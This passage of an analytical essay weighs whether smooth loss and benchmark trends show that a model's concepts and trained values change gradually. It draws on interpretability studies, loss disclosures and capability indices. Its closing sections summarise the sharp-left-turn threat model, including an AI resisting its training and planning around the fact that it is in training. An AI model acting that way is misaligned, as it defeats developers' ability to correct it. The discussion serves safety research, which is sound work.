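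In *Science and Values* (1984), Laudan argued against Kuhn that scientists usually replace the parts of a worldview one at a time, so the break need not be sudden. The change looks like a revolution only to a historian who compares the beginning with the end. Widely spaced checkpoints can likewise make a gradual change in a model look abrupt.

John Worrall replied to Laudan in *Structural Realism* (1989). Augustin Fresnel had treated light as a vibration of the ether and derived equations for how much of it a surface reflects. Maxwell's electromagnetic theory eventually did away with the ether, but it gives the same equations. Worrall concluded that a successful theory's mathematical structure tends to survive even when its picture of what exists does not. He accepted that the structure often survives only approximately, as when Newton's equations reappear as a limiting case of Einstein's.

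Worrall's reply is partly reassuring for learned values, because a translation between old and new concepts would need the structure that survives. But a translation that works for familiar cases can still fail for unusual ones. For example, suppose a rule says that two bells must ring at the same moment. Relativity leaves the rule's meaning intact for two bells in one town. If the bells are on two spacecraft passing each other at great speed, however, observers can disagree about whether they rang together, and the rule has no single meaning until someone revises it.

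### Two ways to add on a clock face

Researchers can compare small neural networks more strictly than historians can compare theories. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and found two quite different methods that reach 100% accuracy. Both methods place the numbers around circles. The Clock method, which Nanda and colleagues had found in their grokking experiments, adds the two numbers' angles.

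The Pizza method averages the two points instead. On a twelve-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 10 and 6 lies in the opposite direction, toward 8. Both pairs add up to 4 on the dial, and every other pair that adds up to 4 also has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. To find the sum, the network only has to identify the line nearest the midpoint, which is like choosing a pair of opposite pizza slices.

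For a circle with frequency w, the methods give a candidate answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza score is close to zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre and has no clear direction. Using several circles compensates for this. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy, three gave 91.4%, and all six gave 100%. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each of the three main circles in that network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

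A small design change could determine which method a network learned. Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary attention with a fixed pattern that treats all positions alike. Networks with little ordinary attention mostly used the Pizza method and those with more used the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. About two thirds of the one-layer networks reached full accuracy without arranging the numbers in circles.

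However, networks with equal accuracy can differ in loss. The formulas imply that a Pizza network will be less confident about some pairs than others, which would raise its loss on those pairs even if every answer were right.

Researchers also dispute how different the methods are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 14, for example, only 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In both kinds of network, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the groups together single out one. This argument is a small-scale version of Worrall's reply, since it finds a common structure in different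 mechanisms. But a component that had learned to read midpoints in a Pizza network still wouldn't work in a Clock network, which doesn't compute them.

### Orbits predicted without Newton's force

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly in systems it had not seen (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect).

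To test whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, researchers looked at how it generalised from a little new data. They fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The network's answers implied a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One of these was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

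Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They took a network that had learned to predict moves and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong but still got the set of legal next moves right. The network seemed to group different positions that allow the same moves. This grouping doesn't hurt performance when the task is to name a legal move, but it matters for a new task, such as judging which player has more pieces.

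These results show that excellent prediction doesn't guarantee that a network uses the concepts a physicist or player would use. They are weaker evidence that the network had a coherent set of different concepts. A formula fitted to bad answers will look strange whatever made the answers bad, and *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) identified a mundane cause. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins are close together in space. It learned this only roughly, so it could hardly have computed a force that depends on accurate distances.

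Liu and colleagues therefore gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added some noise in training to keep errors from building up. The network's concepts then depended on how many past positions it received as input. With two, a linear readout of its activations recovered the force almost exactly (R² of about 0.999) and the dimensions of the elliptical orbit less well (about 0.9). With 100, the readout recovered the ellipse better (about 0.998) than the force (about 0.9). The two-position network resembles Newton's account of motion, and the 100-position network resembles Kepler's, which describes the shape of an orbit without explaining it.

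The reason is easy to see from a standard approximation for short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

A network given only two positions can compute the first two terms directly but needs the force to calculate the acceleration, while a network given a hundred can fit an ellipse and predict the next position along it. Fitting many points also averages out noise, whereas the short formula doubles any error in the current position.

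The network with the longer context had the lower error, even though it relied on the less fundamental theory. In this case, then, lower loss did not indicate a deeper understanding of gravity. But each network also represented the other's quantities fairly well, which suggests that they differed more in emphasis than in their underlying concepts.

### The same picture from different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest match in behaviour, using networks that each draw a single image. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the image shows the network's response to every possible input. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues used ordinary gradient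 descent to train a second network with the same layout, starting from new random weights, to draw the same skull. The two images are effectively identical.

The two networks represent the skull in very different ways. The Picbreeder network represents the skull's left-right symmetry in its early layers and uses it throughout, with separate neurons for features such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network builds the two halves from unrelated patterns, and the symmetry appears only at the output. Varying one weight in the Picbreeder network opened the mouth or made an eye wink, while the same kind of change in the trained network distorted the skull.

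Unlike the others, this comparison is relevant to later training. Two networks that behave identically today could respond very differently to the next round of updates, because the same change in the weights has orderly effects in one and scattered effects in the other. If the same were true of large models, their loss and behaviour before safety training would not reliably predict its effects.

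Whether this is true of large models remains speculative. The experiment used tiny networks, and the orderly one came from human selection rather than training on data. Kumar and colleagues offer suggestive examples from language models. In one, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This is consistent with GPT-3 having several unconnected ways to add, but an old model's mistake on one question has many possible explanations.

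Some internal changes do show in the loss. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studied small networks that compress 10,000 features into fewer dimensions. Narrow networks represented only some of the features, and the share rose continuously with width until it reached 100%. At about that width, the loss went from declining slowly to falling roughly in inverse proportion to width. But in this case the networks gain new features, and those features improve prediction.

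### Reorganisation within a single context

A model's representations can also change while it reads, without further training. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, a long list of words produced by moving at random between neighbouring squares, without telling it about the grid.

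To see whether the model worked it out, they measured

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the model's average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. A low value means that neighbouring words have similar activations. As the list grew longer, E fell and the words' activations arranged themselves in the shape of the grid. In a version with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as one would expect of two fruits. In a later layer they were on opposite sides, where the ring had put them.

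Since the weights stay fixed, no training curve could register this change. Developers could save checkpoints as often as they liked and find the same model each time. (A graph of accuracy against position in the list does show it, because the model gets better at naming a valid next word.)

In Park and colleagues' measurements, accuracy improves slowly at first and then faster, with a kink between the two phases instead of a jump. E declines over a stretch of context before accuracy starts to rise quickly. These changes are more gradual than the "sudden" reorganisation they describe.

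The old concepts were also harder to displace when they were related to each other. When the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the usual Monday-to-Sunday circle remained the strongest pattern in the activations. The new order appeared in weaker directions, but with enough context the model followed it in its answers. So the model added a temporary arrangement and kept the old one, which is closer to acquisition than to restructuring.

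In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) later tested whether models use these temporary arrangements. They mixed lists from two arrangements and found that the model represented both at once, in separate directions. When they transplanted late-layer activations from one run to another, the preference for one arrangement transferred almost completely. The arrangement therefore affects predictions, though the team concludes that the model also copies word pairs it has seen.

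The influence is limited. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The models continued a list well when they could continue it immediately. They did much worse when the list was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer, although the grid was just as clear in their activations. The researchers also gave the models examples of a rule, such as "move two squares down", and asked them to apply it to a new word. The models did poorly, reaching at most about 40% accuracy on the smaller grid, while some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of 2025, did better with words arranged in a line but also failed on grids.

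Lepori and colleagues call such representations largely inert. These results suggest that if a long document gave "person" an unusual meaning, a model might follow the new usage in that document while its ordinary concept stayed unchanged. Nobody has tested this with a concept that matters for a model's values.

### Do better models converge on the same concepts?

Defenders of the argument from smooth curves can reasonably answer most of these examples by saying that simple tasks leave room for many solutions. A large language model has to predict nearly everything that people write about, and perhaps only a few sets of concepts are good enough for that. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their design or training data. Their main reason is that fewer representations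 work for many tasks than for a few. They relate the idea to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth, which Laudan criticized in 1981.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis tests whether models come to represent things alike by comparing which items each model treats as similar. For every image in a set, each model has a list of ten nearest neighbours, and if two models' lists share three images, the overlap is 0.3. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a range of tasks had more overlap with each other than those that did badly. Captioned pictures from Wikipedia allow the same comparison between language and vision models. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours for each caption matched a vision model's neighbours for the corresponding picture.

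If this is right, it limits how much a good model's concepts could change without making its predictions worse. Two frontier models with similar losses would have much the same concepts, as would one model at two late checkpoints.

Later tests have narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even for unrelated representations. Wider networks get higher scores by chance, and so do deeper ones, because researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that one model's picture of a dog might be paired with the other's caption for a boat, and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall arrangement disappeared. The models still converged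 on which items were nearest neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

That conclusion is disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting for the choice of the best pair of layers can remove the apparent global convergence, and they regard the question as open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that models converge in which items they relate, but not in the numerical distances they put between them.

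Comparisons among language models alone give less support for convergence. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) examined models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average similarity of 0.612, compared with 0.864 for untrained models with random weights. These figures suggest that much of the similarity comes from the shared transformer design and that training makes models less similar. But the average may be misleading, since similarity was zero in the embeddings and above 0.9 in the middle and deep layers.

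*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three of four models grouped words on related topics, while only one reliably grouped synonyms with dissimilar spellings. Models may therefore resemble each other because they have learned which words occur together, without sharing deeper concepts. The evidence from research on numbers is mixed. Fu and colleagues found the same repeating patterns in every language model they examined, but also in simple counts of how often each number occurs in text, which involve no model. However, embeddings from models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters all let a simple classifier identify a number's final digit almost perfectly, so large models do converge on usable information about numbers.

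Even strong convergence between models would be little evidence about the edges of a concept, where a change would matter most for values. Suppose two models agree about 990 of 1,000 animals but classify the ten whales and dolphins differently. Their average nearest-neighbour overlap would fall by only a few percentage points, which is easy to miss when scores are already well below 1. Like loss and benchmark averages, this overlap is an aggregate metric that can hide small changes. The convergence results are decent evidence against wholesale replacement of a capable model's concepts, but weak evidence against a change in which beings it counts as people.

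### From possible difference to actual switching

The experiments on sums, orbits and images all compare separate networks. In most cases, the researchers made the networks differ by changing the attention, the number of visible positions or how they found the weights. The experiments show that a task can have several good solutions, but none shows a single network switching from one solution to another.

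A switch of that kind faces an obstacle that scientists do not. Einstein could work out a new theory on paper while astronomers went on using the old one. Gradient descent has to get there through a series of small changes to the weights, and if the intermediate networks predict worse, it will tend to stay where it is, as the BERT model did with its poorer way of handling grammar. (The Bayesian learner in the free-energy argument avoids this obstacle.)

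Even when a network can easily move from one method to another, it might do so slowly. Zhong and colleagues think that some networks use the Clock method on some circles and the Pizza method on others. A network could in principle switch from one method to the other one circle at a time, keeping perfect accuracy throughout, so that its concepts changed completely but gradually.

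## Loss and benchmark trends across frontier models

The argument from smooth curves starts from the observation that the most capable models have improved for years without an obvious break. Its defenders can still point to this if they grant that different concepts may predict equally well. Until recently, outsiders could check only part of the record, because benchmark scores were public but companies rarely disclosed their models' losses. OpenAI published its losses in November 2026, and Anthropic followed in December. Both companies were discussing how to slow frontier development together, and they would need a measure on which to base a shared limit.

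The trends below plot different models by date, so none of them tracks how one network's concepts change over time. At most, they show whether successive models differ by a little or a lot.

### OpenAI's loss curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many methods behind modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a network to predict a very large body of data. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits, defined by perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor their models to a stated standard. He prefers perplexity to benchmarks because models soon master any fixed set of tasks, while perplexity has remained a consistent measure for years and, in his view, has reliably signaled new abilities.

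OpenAI measures the loss of its base models, which are models fresh from pretraining, on a set of the company's own source code. The German news site KIberblick lists the main values in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026):

| Model | Loss (nats) | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation, as in the first ChatGPT |
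| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| Current models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | Large gains in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |

Over this whole range, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean) rises from 37% to 47%. On this measure, the first ChatGPT is ten percentage points below a model that solves problems mathematicians had left open. Pachocki says that soon after OpenAI switched to the model with a loss of 0.76, solutions to such problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread.

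Pachocki expects more abilities that will change the field between losses of 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know which, and thinks that perhaps nobody is testing for them yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's response that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Yudkowsky made the same complaint in 2021, and OpenAI's figures support it, since Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the fact and his forecast for the next interval doesn't specify any ability.

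Plotted by date, the loss of OpenAI's models fell, stayed nearly level for years, and then fell steeply. Mowshowitz reads the curve as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra is large. This pattern probably reflects how the company chose to use its computing power, and isn't evidence of an abrupt change inside any network. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot with training computation on the horizontal axis. The recent fall might not look unusually steep on that plot.

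Part of the shape may also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens at an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 900 nats. If a new tokenizer divides the file into 950 longer tokens and the model predicts it no better, the average rises to about 0.95. This effect could hide a real improvement. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, and has objected that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape, but notes that OpenAI admitted it had little held-out data.

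### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with the company's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan also co-wrote the geometric theory of scaling laws described earlier. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, each company measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

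Even the slopes are hard to interpret, because nobody knows the lowest value, or floor, that either loss can reach. Pachocki acknowledges that near the floor a small improvement could correspond to a large leap. Suppose a loss falls from 0.70 to 0.65. If the floor is 0.60, this removes half of the loss above the floor, but if the floor is 0.30, it removes only an eighth. With the exponent of 0.1 used in earlier examples, the first reduction would take a model about a thousand times larger, and the second a model less than four times larger.

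Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. As a limit on development he finds three faults with it:

- It takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards to solve scientific problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants.
- Developers can move the number by changing the training mix or the format of the test.
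- A cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make models capable.

The first of these is the most serious for the question of stranded values. Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers shape a model's behavior. If it changed the model's concept of harm, the pretraining loss curve could not show the change, however accurate the curve was, because pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning begins.

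### Same loss, different ability

How much can change after the loss has been fixed? To answer this, Kaplan compares loss with a capability index. The research organisation Epoch AI builds the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the index uses item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare people who took different tests. In its usual form, the method gives every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, so that

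expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

comes as close as possible to the known results. On a benchmark with D = 140 and a = 0.1, a model at 130 should score 27%, a model at 140 should score 50% and a model at 150 should score 73%. Not every model has to take every benchmark, provided that there is enough overlap to link them. Epoch sets the units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

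Anthropic has its own version of the index. oaoage gives the following losses and Anthropic scores from Kaplan's post, and the last column adds the public scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's public index (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128 (118–131) |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 (140–144) |
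| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 (144–149) |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137 (131–139) |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by about 15 points on the index. The gap is 14 points in Epoch's figures, and the intervals don't overlap, so it isn't an artifact of Anthropic's scoring. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower index score. The pattern is milder in Anthropic's own models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss and score 130, 133 and 140.

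Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss had nearly equal scores, but their models shared a training recipe. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, presumably starting from much the same base model as GPT-4o. OpenAI measured the loss before the training that raised o1's scores, so the gain is not a breakthrough hidden by the loss curve.

The gain need not involve new concepts. Raschka thinks pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model access it. If that is right, o1 learned a way of working through problems and kept GPT-4o's concepts. This is plausible, but the loss and the index would be the same if reinforcement learning had also changed some of the model's concepts.

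Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how common such gains are. He took 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each base model on recent text, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

index = constant + b × loss + c × release date.

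The fit was close (R² = 0.90), and c came to 6.9 points a year. So of two these models with the same loss, one released a year later would typically score about seven points higher. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as progress at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). Measuring loss on code, web pages or other text made little difference, which weakens the objection about code, at least for these models.

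Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models. If it does, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. The sample is also small, at nineteen models, and release date is a proxy for everything else that changed over those 18 months, including any training aimed at benchmark-like tasks. But even the low end of his interval implies that a good deal of recent progress was not reflected in the loss.

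### The acceleration of 2024 and the Mythos dispute

Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over the most recent two years of its data as over the two before. It dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024 and cites a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon (explained below) in October 2024. Epoch links the change to reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model until September 2024, so either the April date is imprecise or something else was already contributing.

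The change is easy to see in OpenAI's models, which gained 2.5 points on the public index in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and 14 more in the seven months from GPT-4o to o1. By GPT-5.2, in December 2025, they had gained 26 points since GPT-4. Benchmark progress sped up over these years while pretraining loss hardly moved, so the two curves don't confirm each other, though people who say that frontier progress is smooth often mention them together.

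The dispute over whether the line bent again in 2026 concerns Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which seemed to jump above the trend. Anthropic assessed the model with its own version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on those evaluations, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with those on Epoch's public trend line.

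A single model is weak evidence of a bend in the trend. The published interval for GPT-5.2's score runs from 149 to 157. Epoch estimates that the frontier advances 16.6 points a year, so those eight points are about six months of progress. A model several months ahead of the trend could therefore have much the same range of plausible scores as one exactly on it.

### METR's time horizon and its ceiling

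METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, expresses ability in units that are easier to grasp. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR obtained it. Software engineers attempted each of 228 tasks, typically about four times, and METR averaged the times of the successful attempts with a geometric mean. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure. Each model then attempted the tasks repeatedly, and METR fitted

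ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success on tasks that take people t minutes, and α and β are constants. The chance is one half where log₂ t = α/β. With α = 6 and β = 1, the time horizon is 64 minutes. The same model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 24 minutes.

GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update's main results are that GPT-6 Astra completes tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in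 a year, compared with less than fourfold before.

METR's fits don't use release dates, so the exponential growth is a finding, not an assumption. But how steady the growth is depends on the scale used to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed the original tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for models than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A trend that is straight on a logarithmic scale of human time would be curved on a scale of difficulty for models. The Epoch index doesn't convert difficulty into human time, but this leaves it without an outside unit, such as hours, to check its scale against.

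The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual engineers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error multiplies every task's human time by the same number, which moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. At the current rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months.

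METR's original suite had too few tasks hard enough for the most capable models. Its estimated limit for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had few very long tasks, that the human completion times for many of those were estimates, and that the model solved nearly everything. When a model fails only a handful of tasks, its estimated limit depends almost entirely on that handful. The interval covers more than three and a half doublings, too wide to distinguish a large jump from an ordinary step. METR's original chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026 and was poorly suited to showing whether that model had broken the trend.

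The tasks in these measures also differ from ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates an extrapolated time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for 1 September 2026, compared with about 12 minutes in data on how OpenAI staff use AI and 9 minutes in similar data from Google. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the top two models on the Epoch index both fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees on real tasks from its own work. A smooth trend on tasks with clear right answers may therefore be weak evidence of how ability develops on other tasks.

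### From never to every time

The success rate on one hard task can change far more abruptly than an average over many tasks. Suppose evaluators ask models to break into a simulated company network, and count an attempt as a success only if the model takes over the whole network. One model might fail every attempt and its successor might succeed in every attempt, even if the two have similar scores on a capability index.

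Under METR's formula, with β = 1 and a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, the average success rate on tasks of a given length takes about 21 months to rise from 5% to 95%. The average could rise this gradually even if each task goes from failure to success quickly, because individual tasks can change at any point in that period.

In the example, the underlying ability might still have grown gradually. Breaking into a network takes many steps, so a modest gain in reliability at each step can turn almost certain failure into almost certain success, as with exact-match marking. Or the newer model might have gained a skill that the older one lacked. A record of where the older model failed in each attempt would help distinguish these explanations. Failures at many different steps would suggest poor reliability, while repeated failure at the same step would suggest a missing skill.

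A loss curve wouldn't settle the matter. Pachocki associates losses below 0.8 with large gains in computer security, but nobody could tell from OpenAI's curve at what loss a model would be able to break into a particular computer network. Either explanation would also describe a model acquiring an ability, since a model can learn to break into a network without any change in its concepts of ownership, permission or harm.

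### Which changes would bend the trend

As with the loss, a sudden difference between two models shows in a capability index only if it is broad. In an index that is a plain average of 40 benchmarks, a jump from 10% to 90% on one benchmark raises the average by only two points, which looks like ordinary progress, compared with 80 points if all 40 scores made the same jump. The Epoch index combines scores differently, but it also dilutes a jump on one benchmark when most other results are on trend.

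The charts also have few points because companies release only a few of the models they train, and the most advanced model on OpenAI's chart is an internal one. An ability that appears partway through a training run, or in a model that is never released, becomes public late or not at all. The features that Ge and colleagues tracked turned sharply within the first 1% of training, a change that a chart with one point per finished model could not show.

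Steady trends are evidence for Christiano's view that the general usefulness of AI grows gradually. No released model has leapt years ahead of its predecessors on most tasks at once. The clearest break so far, in 2024, was a change in the speed of progress rather than a jump in ability. So it is reasonable to expect the next frontier model to be a moderate step beyond the last in overall ability. This matters for safety because developers can test whether their methods of teaching values still work as models gradually become stronger.

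Such expectations should have wide margins of error. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative, and by November GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of about a working week.

Steady benchmark trends are only weak evidence that models' concepts change gradually. If a new model had an entirely different and much better set of concepts, it would probably do better on most tasks, and its scores would rise above the trend. The steady trend is some evidence that this hasn't happened between releases, but it is no evidence against a change to different concepts that let a model answer benchmark questions equally well.

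## Whether a hidden change carries learned values with it

Even if a model's concepts sometimes change abruptly while its loss falls smoothly, a value that developers trained earlier might survive. Such a value involves a concept, such as *harm*, and a disposition to act on it, such as refusing to help with harmful requests. Further training could change what the concept covers, so that the model applies the value to the wrong things, or it could leave the concept alone and weaken the disposition. Only a changed concept amounts to an ontological crisis, but either change could lower the refusal rate, so a drop in that rate doesn't show which one occurred.

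### The sharp left turn, claim by claim

The best-known argument that values will fail to keep up with abilities is the "sharp left turn", which Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicted that some team will eventually train a system that can master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training in them. He expects the system's abilities to improve suddenly and its good behaviour to break down at the same time.

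Soares argues that many different training tasks teach much the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons share a simple logical structure. Training therefore tends to produce general competence, but nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards the ones its developers intended. A capable system also has an incentive to resist some of its training, since it can achieve very little once it is shut down. He compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and hunger and sexual desire served that end well enough for a long time, but people invented condoms once they could reason about reproduction.

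People in this example still want food and sex and still know what these are, so nothing is stranded in de Blanc's sense. Those drives matched reproduction only under the old conditions, and people's new abilities changed those conditions. Soares's worry could therefore come true in a model whose concepts never changed, so proof that concepts change gradually would not rule it out.

Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, divided the scenario into separate claims, two of them optional. Most would hold just as well if change were gradual:

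| Claim | Does it need a sudden change? |
|---|---|
| Capabilities generalise to many domains | No. They could spread over years. |
| Optional: they generalise in all domains at the same time | No. Many skills could improve together slowly. |
| Optional: they generalise in a discrete phase transition | Yes, by definition. |
| Alignment methods that used to work fail during the transition | No. A method can stop working at a level of ability that models reach gradually. |
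| People can't intervene because they don't notice in time | Mostly. Slow change is easier to notice, but people may not be paying attention. |
| People can't intervene because they notice but can't solve the problem in time | No. This depends on how fast alignment research moves. |

Krakovna and colleagues also suggest how abilities could improve suddenly. A model might improve continuously at many skills that are all of limited use until it gains one more. For example, it might learn to plan well before it learns that it is a system in training, and then be able to plan around that fact. The induction heads that Singh and colleagues studied were a tiny example of the same structure, because no part of the mechanism helped much until the others worked. A model with a long-term memory might also accumulate knowledge until it passes a critical point. Its weights would not change, so no training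 curve could show the transition.

### A left turn that need not be sharp

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reviews the dispute and ends up mostly pessimistic. He thinks evolution is a poor analogy for how developers train AI, but he is concerned about open-ended learning, in which people generate ideas, keep the ones that hold up and build on them. Humans have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains they had 100,000 years ago. They have also created options that did not exist when their drives evolved, such as ice cream and video games.

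Byrnes expects an AI that learns in this way to keep changing its own ideas, options and ontology, with no guarantee that its values will still apply as developers intended. He would bet that this kind of learning will arrive gradually, perhaps over a couple of years, rather than in a single training run. He worries about how far the changes eventually go, regardless of how suddenly they begin.

Byrnes thought the models available in early 2025 had little or none of this ability. Models have since solved open problems in mathematics, but software can check proofs there with perfect accuracy. Byrnes was more interested in fields like law, philosophy and business, where no such check exists.

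Byrnes also sets out the optimists' case, which he takes mainly from Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope. They argue that knowing what you want is usually easier than knowing how to bring it about. Someone who doesn't know how to engineer a plague can still firmly oppose engineering one, and a model's values could likewise cover things it can't do yet. He replies that this works only if the values are robust to repeated changes in the model's ideas and options, and whether they are is the point in dispute.

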